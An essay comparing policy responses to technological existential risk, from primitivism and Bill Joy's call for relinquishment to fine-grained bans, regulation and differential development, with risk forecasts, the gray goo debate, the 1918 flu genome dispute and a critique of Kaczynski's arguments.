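# Restricting, regulating or rejecting technology as responses to existential risk

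## What are the possible responses, and how can they be compared?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this definition in 2002, and most later work uses some version of it. Asteroids and volcanoes pose such risks, but researchers in the field attribute most of the danger to technology, including nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, artificial intelligence, and inventions not yet made. They disagree about how to respond. Some would ban whole fields of research, and a few would give up industrial society altogether. Others would license and monitor dangerous uses, or speed up protective inventions and delay destructive ones. Still others think humanity will become safe only by developing more advanced technology, with precautions.

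### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Extinction is the simpler half of the definition. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that left the Chicxulub crater 66 million years ago, could cause it. But ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species* that some scholars think a few human populations would survive such an impact.

An example of the other half is a world government that outlaws all new science after a disaster and becomes so secure that no later generation can repeal the ban. The ban would kill nobody, and people might live in tolerable comfort for a million years, with the medicine and physics of the year it began, until a natural event wiped them out. On Bostrom's definition, this permanent stagnation is also an existential catastrophe, because humanity could never become what it otherwise might have.

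In that example a restriction on technology causes the catastrophe, so the definition affects the choice between responses. Whether the outcome counts as a catastrophe depends on what one takes humanity's potential to be. Critics whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites object that Bostrom's picture of a desirable future draws heavily on transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to alter and improve human beings), and that most people alive today would probably not share that picture. Someone who accepts the objection may see a stable, modest, low-technology world as a good outcome. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion unsettled in other ways too, including whether to define a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value (the value of the future averaged over the ways it might go). The choice matters for a ban that people could repeal but almost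 certainly never would. Such a ban leaves the potential intact but destroys most of the expected value, at least for anyone who expected much from later science.

### Natural risk, technological risk and dual use

Natural risks, those that would exist without human activity, are small, and scientists can roughly estimate some of them. Astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, which puts the chance of an impact by one that size in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. The vast lava floods that contributed to several mass extinctions occur once every 20 to 30 million years. The long survival of the genus *Homo* sets a low upper limit on the combined risk from all natural hazards.

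Technological risks come from what people make, whether the harm is deliberate, accidental or a by-product, and there is no comparable record for them. The line between natural and technological risks is slightly blurred (ÓhÉigeartaigh groups natural pandemics with the human-caused risks, because human contact does so much to spread them), but it is clear enough for most purposes. He doubts that most of the familiar technological dangers could kill everyone on their own. One modelling team estimates that over 5 billion people could die after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, while another expects less soot and a milder outcome. Even the worse case would probably leave survivors. He thinks the greatest direct risk of extinction plausibly comes from technologies that do not exist yet. That is a problem for any policy that relies on a list of banned technologies.

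Much of the relevant technology is also dual-use, meaning it can be used for both benefit and serious harm. In synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms or their parts, methods that help a laboratory build a vaccine can also help it build a virus worse than any in nature. The money and skill needed are falling, so small groups may one day be able to do this. Few groups would want to, but Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to wipe out everyone except several thousand of its own members, tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out attacks with nerve agents. Dual-use technology is harder to give up than nuclear warheads, which numbered over 70,000 worldwide in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023. States could scrap most of those warheads without losing anything that hospitals use, whereas scrapping most of the world's equipment for making DNA would mean losing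 medical uses too.

### How large is the risk?

The best-known estimate is from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. He put the risk from artificial intelligence whose aims conflict with human ones at one in ten, more than half of the total. Specialists surveyed in 2008 gave a similar overall estimate, a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100.

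In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the same question. It recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two, and had them argue with one another for months. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 20%. The median superforecaster put them at 1% and 9%.

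Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared the superforecasters' medians with Ord's figures. The estimates cover slightly different things, because the tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000 by 2100, whereas Ord counts every kind of existential catastrophe up to 2120.

| Cause | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0.38% | 10% |
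| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Non-anthropogenic (natural) causes | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| Total, all causes | 1% | 16.67% |

Natural causes make up a very small part of both totals. The two sets of estimates agree little on the other risks. Artificial intelligence is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war in Ord's figures and about five times as dangerous in the superforecasters'. The estimates for engineered pathogens differ by a factor of 330. The lower estimate comes from a single survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders feared that a long open discussion would spread dangerous information.

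The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports the views of a panel questioned in May and June 2026. If artificial intelligence advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert on the panel puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the chance of one related to artificial intelligence at 10%. If progress is slow, the second estimate falls to 2%. "Catastrophe" here again means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, which is far short of extinction.

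All of these numbers are judgements rather than measurements. Ord offers his as showing "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". The methods range from opinion polls to toy models and fault trees (diagrams of the failures that would have to coincide), and *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) finds limitations in every one. Argument does not seem to help much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side in the tournament materially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since nobody could show they were wrong for decades.

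The short-range results don't show which group forecasts better either. On 38 of the tournament's questions resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters did equally well, and that both had underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. The choice of experts may have mattered, since about 42% of them, against 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about existential risk is common. Wording may matter even more. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that, in a survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts with settled views were probably less susceptible. That is probably right, but even a much smaller effect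 could still be far larger than the disagreement between Ord and the superforecasters.

### Seven responses, from the most given up to the least

Primitivism is the view that people should abandon industrial technology, or even all technology developed since farming began. This would end synthetic biology without a separate policy on it, because the laboratories depend on electricity, refrigeration and the chemical industry.

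Relinquishment is narrower. It means choosing not to develop a technology, or not to seek the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous. Broad relinquishment gives up a whole field, as the computer scientist Bill Joy urged in a 2000 essay. Applied here, it would forbid all laboratories, including those of vaccine makers, from designing or building genetic material. It would not affect other technologies, such as telescopes, power stations and ordinary medicine.

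Fine-grained relinquishment gives up only particular dangerous applications or experiments and lets the rest of the field continue. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh recounts that in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making "mirror bacteria", but did not seek to restrict the rest of synthetic biology. The molecules of life have a handedness, and mirror bacteria, which could in principle be built, would be made from molecules of the opposite hand. The biologists argued that such organisms would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

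Under selective regulation, a technology is legal, but the authorities license, monitor or forbid its dangerous uses. For example, a government might require every company that makes DNA to order to check each sequence against a list of known pathogens and verify the customer's identity. The boundary between selective regulation and fine-grained relinquishment is not sharp. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing or using biological weapons, could count as either, because its parties renounced one application of biology outright but did so through a rule on use. A workable test is whether anyone may still do the dangerous thing. The biologists concluded that no one should create mirror bacteria, whereas a licensing system lets qualified people do the licensed activity.

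Differential technological development means delaying technologies that raise risk and speeding up those that lower it. For example, a research funder could pay now for rapid vaccines and for sensors that detect new diseases early, and withhold money from work on making viruses more contagious until those defences exist.

Development under safeguards means deliberately pursuing advanced technology, with safety measures, to lower risk. Its supporters would want synthetic biology to become very powerful, since a society that can design a cure in days is at less risk from plagues of any origin. They would do the hazardous work in high-containment laboratories, perhaps with organisms that cannot survive outside them.

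Carrying on as now gives up nothing further. The existing weapons treaty and national laboratory regulations stay in place, but nobody adds to them because of existential risk. Curiosity, profit and military demand determine which parts of biology advance and when.

### Which of them fit together

Primitivism excludes all the other responses, since it leaves nothing to license, reorder or safeguard. Broad relinquishment excludes the milder responses only within the field it covers, so a society could consistently give up nanotechnology entirely while regulating synthetic biology. Most of the serious dispute is over which fields, if any, are dangerous enough to relinquish rather than develop under safeguards.

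The middle responses combine easily. A government can stop work on mirror bacteria, screen DNA orders, fund vaccines first and still aim for very advanced biology eventually. People who favour safeguards usually need some of these measures too, because safeguards are voluntary unless someone enforces them. Responses can also follow one another. A ban that lasts until containment improves is temporary relinquishment followed by development under safeguards, so the two camps differ partly in whether they intend the ban to end.

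Even compatible measures can hinder each other when research has dual uses. Researchers may need to handle a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine against it, and a strict licensing requirement then slows work that differential development is meant to speed up.

### Five criteria

Five questions allow a comparison of responses as unlike as these.

1. Which risks does the response remove? A ban on synthetic biology, if everyone obeyed it, would remove the engineered pandemic and do nothing about nuclear war. It would also miss any danger from a technology that nobody has thought to name.

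2. Which risks does it leave or create? Every restriction leaves the natural hazards in place, and some restrictions weaken the defences against them. Delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to whatever dangers build up with time. There is a political risk as well: ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the worry that stakes as high as extinction could serve to justify authoritarian government or pre-emptive war.

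3. What cooperation does it need? One country can fund vaccines by itself and gain from doing so. A halt to mirror bacteria fails if a single capable laboratory anywhere declines to join. The number of parties who must agree matters here, and so does how easily they could cheat and how much they would gain by it.

4. What does it cost if the danger was overstated? The spread of the estimates gives this question its weight. Suppose that a ban on synthetic biology removed the whole risk from engineered pathogens. On Ord's figure it would avert a 1-in-30 chance of catastrophe, and on the superforecasters' a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction. The medicines forgone would be the same in both cases.

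5. Can people reverse it? A funder can change its priorities within a year, and a legislature can repeal a licensing law. A field that has been dead for two generations has lost its teachers and its unwritten skills, and a society that had dismantled its industry might never manage to rebuild it. Permission can be irreversible too, because nobody can recall a self-replicating organism once it has spread, or make a published method secret again.

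## Why give up whole kinds of technology?

The policy of giving up a whole field of technology is known mostly through Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000. Joy argued that people should stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, because it could lead to human extinction. He was an unlikely person to argue this, because he was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines and looked forward to it. Kurzweil later wrote one of the most careful replies to the essay.

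### The argument, premise by premise

Joy's essay moves between autobiography, science fiction and the history of the atomic bomb, and never sets out its argument in order. The argument has five premises.

1. The three technologies can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered virus can make more of itself. In nanotechnology Joy feared "gray goo". Assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule, might escape from a laboratory, feed on living matter and turn the biosphere into more assemblers. In robotics he feared a machine that could build improved versions of itself and so found a competing species.

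2. Misusing them takes knowledge and little else. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually needed large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials, so that individuals could do harm on a scale once open only to states.

3. Commerce drives them. Governments developed the weapons of the twentieth century, largely in their own laboratories. Companies are developing the new technologies, under competitive pressure, by small steps that each look sensible. Nobody makes a profit by publicising the dangers.

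4. Destructive uses are easier than constructive ones. Joy asserted this of nanotechnology, by comparison with nuclear technology. He added that an attacker would not need to be suicidal, since a device could target one region or one genetically distinct group.

5. Defences would be as dangerous as the threat. K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had made nanotechnology famous, proposed a shield of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, like an immune system for the whole biosphere. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He expected similar trouble with shields against robots and engineered organisms, and doubted that any would be ready in time.

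If all this is right, dangerous knowledge will spread as soon as it exists, someone will eventually misuse it or make a mistake, and no defence will hold. The only chance to control it would be before its discovery. Joy therefore called for relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He also considered escape into space, but most people would have to stay behind and the danger might follow those who left.

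The conclusion doesn't require extinction to be likely. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a "better than even chance" of surviving. Joy thought either estimate implied far too much risk to accept in exchange for longer lives and more possessions, though he did not deny that the technologies might cure most diseases.

How much he wanted to give up is less clear than his critics usually assume. He wrote of "certain" technologies in the three fields but didn't list them. He thought golden rice, a crop with genes added to supply vitamin A, was probably good if its makers took care. But a rule against seeking knowledge has to be broad, because nobody knows exactly what an experiment will reveal before doing it, and his critics attacked the broad reading.

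### What inspectors would have to see

Joy called verification difficult but not unsolvable, and was encouraged by the American renunciation of biological weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention. He said verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. In 1945 states could separate military from commercial nuclear technology reasonably well, and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. Neither is true of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

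Joy therefore wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would have to open their work to inspectors, which he thought they would accept only with new protection for their intellectual property. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even at great personal sacrifice. Everyone would lose some privacy and freedom of action, and he expected strong resistance. He didn't say who would run the inspections or what would happen to a country that refused them.

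If a few people with the right knowledge can build a plague, inspectors enforcing a ban must be able to find such people anywhere. The less anyone needs beyond that knowledge, the stronger the case for a ban and the more intrusive its enforcement. People who favored continuing development faced the same problem. Kurzweil's list of protections includes computer-assisted police surveillance, and he expected balancing privacy and safety to be one of the hard problems of the century.

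### Could tiny machines consume the biosphere?

In the same month that Joy's essay appeared, Freitas (2000) published the most detailed reply to the fear of gray goo. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, he tried to calculate how fast self-copying machines could consume all living things.

He began with the frightening case, in which nothing slows the machines down. The simplest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms, weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and take perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. Living matter on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. Roughly 23% of that is carbon, the main ingredient of the machines, so a swarm could reach about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg before the carbon ran out. If the swarm grows exponentially, its mass after time *t* is

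M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the copying time. The time to reach the final mass is then τ multiplied by the natural logarithm of M/M₀. That comes to 100 × 76, or 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

Freitas then added physical limits on how fast the machines could spread. Machines drifting on the wind from a single site would need about a month to cover the globe, but an attacker could avoid that delay by releasing them in many places. Shortages of certain elements would also slow them. The designs of the time used far more sulphur than living things contain, and the shortage could make copying up to 41 times slower.

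Heat is a harder limit to overcome. The machines would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram of matter they transformed, which would warm their surroundings. A swarm that worked slowly enough to raise global temperatures by only 4°C, about the level he thought would be detected immediately, would need some 20 months to finish. A faster swarm would cause more warming and be detected sooner.

So the calculation offers a warning period, which is useful only if someone can then destroy the swarm. In an internet mailing list discussion that May, Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed the hard numbers but objected, among other concerns, that gray goo could wipe out the world many times over before anyone finished the sophisticated defences Freitas had in mind. Bradbury (2000) answered that existing sensors could already find very small hot spots, which addresses detection but not how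 to stop the swarm. Later that year, Joy said that a shield of the kind Freitas wanted looked so "outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it.

A better reason for calm is that gray goo would be very hard to make. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote a list of five things that one tiny device would have to do: move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry its own blueprints and computer, digest whatever it finds, and build copies from the result. A factory that used molecular machines to make goods would need only the last of these abilities. Its parts would be inert outside the factory, so no accident there could release gray goo. By then Drexler himself had come to share this view. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he held that manufacturing without self-replication would be simpler and more efficient,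 and complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious issues.

This counts against two of Joy's premises. Self-replication is an optional feature of nanotechnology, and the catastrophe he described would take more engineering than the useful product. A determined group might still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, since it is physically possible, but there are easier ways to do harm with molecular manufacturing. Another contributor to the mailing list predicted in 2000 that the first military results would be better jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons, so Freitas could be right in every detail and there could still be no safe path to the technology. The danger would then be an arms race, which Joy also feared.

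### Replication and the social brakes

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid thought Joy had left society out of his forecast. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) describes technology and society as evolving together, each changing the other's course. Forecasters who look only at the technology tend to miss this. A physicist named Langer predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat every home and power family rockets. In 1974, experts still expected about 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but around 100 existed when Brown and Duguid wrote.

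The first of their two objections is that replication always depends on surroundings that people can alter. Thomas Malthus's projections implied that world population would be 256 times larger by 2000, but it grew about sixfold. Hygiene and public health rules have repeatedly slowed the spread of disease. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading.

This objection is a good one for machines, since any early self-copying device would depend on an artificial environment that its makers control. It is much weaker for disease, because living cells already supply everything a virus needs to reproduce. The 1918 influenza virus killed about 50 million people without running out of hosts, and an engineered pathogen could kill as many or more. Joy's premise about self-replication therefore still holds for genetics, where organisms already copy themselves.

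Their other objection is to Joy's picture of a commercial race with "no plan, no control, no brakes". In the late 1990s genetically modified crops looked unstoppable, but within a few years European regulators, Indian protesters and American activists had put the industry on the defensive. One company had earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it turned up in other crops. Commerce does have brakes, but they work on firms that need customers, and many of Joy's fears concern people who don't, such as Aum Shinrikyo, which a consumer boycott would not have deterred.

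Brown and Duguid are more convincing when they say that Joy relied too much on principled scientists refusing to do dangerous work. They want new institutions instead, like those created after the atomic bomb. They also warn that exaggerated threats lead to harmful responses, as when Malthus's predictions helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

### Can anyone judge a technology in advance?

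In his MIT Technology Review column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos argued that people don't know enough to choose which knowledge to give up. For example, engineers networked computers around 1970 to avoid the cost of buying more machines, but the network succeeded because it let people share information. Radar began as a tool of war and became essential to civil aviation. Dertouzos said that people can't tell even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly decide such questions beforehand.

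Kurzweil, though he also rejected Joy's remedy, called this irrelevant. In his exchange with Dertouzos, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he pointed out that nobody needs to foresee every use of biotechnology to see the danger of every college laboratory being able to make a new pathogen. He was right, because judging a technology as a whole is much harder than spotting one catastrophic use of it. People who cannot foresee a technology's harms are also in no position to promise that there will be none.

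Dertouzos answered that technology is like an axe, which can build a house or kill an adversary. He argued that the ratio of good to evil uses equals the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant. Even if he is right, the danger increases if, as Joy claimed, the harm each person can do keeps growing. If one person in ten million would kill as many others as possible, there are about 800 such people in the world today. Police could deal with them if they had only axes, but a single one with an engineered plague might cause a catastrophe.

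Dertouzos did want people to stay alert and stop "when danger is imminent". That is sensible advice for a car or a power station, but it fails for a published genome or a spreading organism, which nobody can recall. His objection somewhat weakens the case for broad relinquishment, because a ban on a whole field also forbids uses that nobody has yet imagined, but it is much weaker against a ban on a single experiment with a known hazard.

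### Would a broad ban work?

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of Joy's account of the danger and said he often defended its feasibility against sceptics, but he disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that nanotechnology is the end result of a long trend towards smaller devices, advanced by a great many projects with different aims, so there is no single programme to cancel. In his view, a ban would deprive cancer patients of future treatments and be "economic suicide" for any country that obeyed it. It would also push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

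Max More, a philosopher and transhumanist, went further in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He wrote that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and that they had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He argued that a partial ban would be worse than none because it would disarm only responsible people. Freitas and Merkle similarly argue that a ban on nanotechnology would fail, and that until it did, it would mainly slow the people working on defences.

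The claim that banned research would continue underground needs more support than any of them gives it. Kurzweil says it would continue "unimpeded", but he also says progress comes from a vast number of open commercial projects. If that is true, closing those projects would deprive a secret laboratory of suppliers, trained staff and published results, so its work might continue, but more slowly. Freitas and Merkle quote a historical example that is even weaker. Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and the writer they quote holds this responsible for German missiles falling on London rather than British ones on Germany, but many other events in those seventy years could have contributed.

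A serious problem remains, because a ban helps only to the extent that the most dangerous people obey it or lack the means to break it. Joy's own premise about knowledge implies that those means will become easy to obtain.

More's ethical objection would apply even if a ban worked. He said that people were already dying of diseases and old age that these technologies might cure, and that he could not reconcile prolonging that suffering with any plausible ethics. He also said that survival alone was not enough for him, and that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival. Few people would go that far, although a permanent ban could itself count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

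### The case for giving up less

Kurzweil proposed fine-grained relinquishment instead. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not build physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also suggested banning devices that carry the full instructions for copying themselves. Under the alternative, known as the broadcast architecture, devices would have to request the instructions from a secure central computer and would stop multiplying if the computer did not send them.

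Several opponents of a broad ban supported narrow ones. In 2000, Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building self-copying machines that could forage for themselves, though he exempted computer simulations. Drexler and a colleague wrote in 2004 that building anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited".

As More pointed out, reckless developers would ignore narrow bans too, so the argument about driving work underground applies to Kurzweil's proposal as well as to Joy's. But developers would lose very little by obeying the narrow ban. If factories can make everything people want without free-living replicators, companies and countries can give up the replicators without losing any products or industries. Fewer people would then have a reason to cheat, and inspectors could concentrate on those who do.

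Unfortunately, the proposal works best where the danger is most speculative. Kurzweil conceded that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, because organisms carry their own instructions. He hoped that nanotechnology would one day replace DNA with something more controllable. Until then, a narrow ban in biology has to forbid particular organisms, experiments or publications, even though the same methods are also used in medicine.

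Joy's last premise, about defences, has held up worst as a general claim. His evidence was the hypothetical shield of nanomachines, and he extended the point to genetics and robotics with very little argument. It isn't true of every defence, since a vaccine is less dangerous than the disease. Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a test case because they are artificial and copy themselves. He put the damage they had done at less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers. He added that people release them more freely, and respond to them more casually, because they rarely kill anyone.

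That comparison is only mildly reassuring, because antivirus companies usually learn from the first victims, and the owner of an infected machine can wipe it and start again. Freitas and Merkle also favour strong defences, but they give an example that supports Joy's case. They describe an Austrian programmer who put a program online that let anybody produce a malicious virus in a few clicks. They conclude that skilled people write such things out of curiosity and less skilled people release them.

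### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil agreed that the genome of the 1918 influenza virus should not have been made public. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, and the American government published its full genome in GenBank, a public online database. The journal *Science* had made this a condition of printing the research. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) reports that he asked on 9 October for the data to be removed immediately. Eight days later he and Joy published an article together in the *New York Times*.

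Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called the decision to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus extremely foolish. They wrote that the genome was in effect the design of a weapon, and more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb for two reasons. First, making the virus would require no plutonium or enriched uranium. Building it from scratch would be difficult but far from impossible, and they thought it would be easier to put the eight published genes into an ordinary influenza virus. Second, a contagious and deadly virus could kill tens of millions of people, while an atomic bomb in a city might kill a million.

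Supporters of publication said the data would help scientists detect and resist future pandemics. Joy and Kurzweil answered that the journal could have published the useful findings, such as a mutation that might partly explain the virus's deadliness, without the complete sequence. They said scientists who needed the rest could have received it under security conditions. They wanted international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications. They also wanted a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological threats.

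Kurzweil and Joy had each moved some way towards the other, at least on this subject. Kurzweil was now asking scientists to withhold knowledge, whereas his earlier examples were devices that engineers should not build. Joy was asking for a huge defensive programme, five years after arguing that defences against such technologies would be as dangerous as the technologies. He had already said in 2003 that the aim should be to give "the good guys a head start". Neither proposed to end research on influenza, so the restriction they agreed on was fine-grained.

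The article, which Joy wrote with Kurzweil, also repeats Joy's premise about knowledge almost unchanged. This premise is the strongest of the five, although "knowledge alone" overstates it, since Joy and Kurzweil admit that making the virus takes skill. The premise also explains why their remedy came too late. The sequence had been public for more than a week when the article appeared, and they compared withdrawing it to getting horses back into a barn.

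The agreement did not settle the general question. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) reports that the campaign group ETC had called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until the safety issues were resolved. Hughes argues for regulation instead.

### Joy's dates

Joy wrote in 2000 that the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". No one has yet built a general-purpose assembler. He also expected molecular electronics, which would use single molecules as circuit parts, to become enormously lucrative before 2010. It didn't, and computers kept improving by other means.

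Kurzweil was only a little more cautious. He put self-replicating nanomachines at least one decade away and probably more than two, and told Dertouzos that specialists expected them in the 2020s, if not sooner. In Partisan Review (2002) he recalled a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who thought they were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take that long at the current rate of progress, but said the rate was doubling every ten years. On that assumption, a century of progress would take about thirty years, and the machines would arrive in the early 2030s. Nothing so far suggests that they are close, and the biologist's guess looks better than Kurzweil's.

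A broad ban in 2000 would have stopped twenty years of useful work on small structures in order to prevent assemblers, which were never built. The missed date doesn't prove that assemblers are impossible.

His other prediction, that advances in computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, has aged much better. Dertouzos objected that chips do not become smarter by running faster, just as people do not become brighter by moving their arms faster. Brown and Duguid judged that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning ability and common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a robotics conference in 2000 where experts, using a scale from zero to five, gave a zero to the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings.

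Computers now converse fluently, write working software and prove new mathematical results, and greater computing power has been one of the main reasons. The sceptics were too confident about language. The deadline for Joy's forecast is a little over three years away, and whether it comes true depends on what he meant by a robot. Software has come much closer to human ability than machines with bodies have. No robot can yet build a copy of itself from raw materials, which was the step Joy feared most and thought would be small once an intelligent robot existed.

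## Would life without advanced technology be safer?

Primitivists would go much further than Joy and give up all of industrial society, and some would give up farming too. Verdoux (2009) calls this "comprehensive relinquishment" in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*. It appeals as a response to existential risk because people who can't make hydrogen bombs or engineered viruses can't wipe themselves out with them. People also lived without advanced technology for hundreds of thousands of years, so we have a much longer record of the dangers of living that way than of the dangers of any modern invention.

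### Zerzan and Kaczynski

John Zerzan, an American anarchist writer, rejects farming and nearly everything that followed from it. In *Agriculture*, he blames farming for turning land into an instrument of production and other species into objects, and says that despotism, war and impoverishment came soon afterwards. The introduction to *Fifth Estate* magazine's printing of the essay says he dates human decline even earlier, from the arrival of language, time, number and art. In *Future Primitive*, he holds the division of labour largely responsible for the present global crisis. His main complaint is that civilization alienates people from nature and from one another, which he could still object to even if industrial society were certain to last for ever.

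Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor at Berkeley, wanted to end industrial technology but keep farming. Between 1978 and 1995 he murdered three people and wounded 23 with bombs, and he got his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, published by threatening to kill more. He died in prison in 2023. Moen (2019) argues in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that philosophers should answer Kaczynski's ideas despite his crimes, because the worst outcome is for the ideas to be widely known but never carefully criticised.

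Kaczynski accepted what he called small-scale technology, which a village can maintain without outside help, such as a water wheel or a blacksmith's forge. He rejected technology that depends on large organisations. A refrigerator, for example, needs factory-made parts and a reliable supply of electricity. He also dismissed the idea that life before civilization was idyllic, and wrote a separate critique of primitivists who believed it.

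### Is industrial technology one system?

People who favour regulation or fine-grained relinquishment assume that the dangerous parts of technology can be removed and the rest kept. Kaczynski denied this. He said that modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computing and a society rich enough to build advanced equipment, so nobody can keep the medicine without keeping the whole system. He also thought that people could not refuse inventions one at a time, because each looks beneficial when it arrives. The car was optional at first, but then cities spread out and many people could no longer get to work without one. Finally, he thought that countries that hold back lose out to their rivals, as when a country gives up fossil fuels and leaves more of them for others.

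The medical example supports his argument less than he thought. Hospitals need a large chemical industry, but that industry can exist without making nerve gas, and hospitals don't need hydrogen bombs. Medicine can depend on most of modern technology without depending on its most dangerous products. Separating the two is harder where the same methods have both medical and dangerous uses, as they do in much of biology.

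His point about competition is much better, and Moen largely accepts it. People can't predict the effects of a new technology well, and anyone who holds back falls behind competitors who don't. But competition is an even bigger problem for primitivism than for regulation. A country that licensed its gene laboratories would fall a little behind its rivals, but one that dismantled its industry would be unable to defend itself against them. As Moen says, industrial civilization would have to shut down almost everywhere at once.

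Moen mainly objects that Kaczynski counts the harms of technology and ignores its benefits. Average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, but Kaczynski hardly seems to regard this as a gain. He wrote that primitive people could accept the risk of disease "stoically", and Moen asks why people in industrial societies could not be equally stoical about bureaucracy and pollution. Kaczynski also claimed that industrial society has only two possible futures, extinction or a life like that of domestic animals. He gave no good reason for ruling out others, and elsewhere he insisted that no society can predict its own development for long.

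### Who argues from extinction?

Most of the argument in Kaczynski's manifesto concerns freedom and dignity. He wrote that he would oppose industrial society even if most people in it were satisfied. He later developed a separate argument about extinction in a 2011 essay and in his book *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016).

Kaczynski's argument begins with "self-propagating systems", which *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (Kaczynski, 2011) defines as systems that tend to promote their own survival and propagation. Organisms are the obvious example, but he also applied the idea to human groups. The economist Robin Hanson sets out the rest of the argument, with quotations from the book, in *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory* on the blog Overcoming Bias.

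Natural selection favours systems that pursue short-term advantage, because those that spend resources preparing for a distant breakdown fall behind. This does little harm while the competitors are small. Bacteria move and communicate over a few metres, so the failure of one colony doesn't threaten the planet. But human groups grow as large as transport and communication allow, and modern technology lets a few of them span the world. It also links them so tightly that a breakdown in one place can spread everywhere. Kaczynski expected these groups to compete without restraint until they pushed conditions on Earth so far outside their old limits that complex organisms had almost no chance of surviving. He thought the same process explained why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. He concluded that an early collapse would be better than a late one, even if nuclear war caused it, because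 some people would survive an early one.

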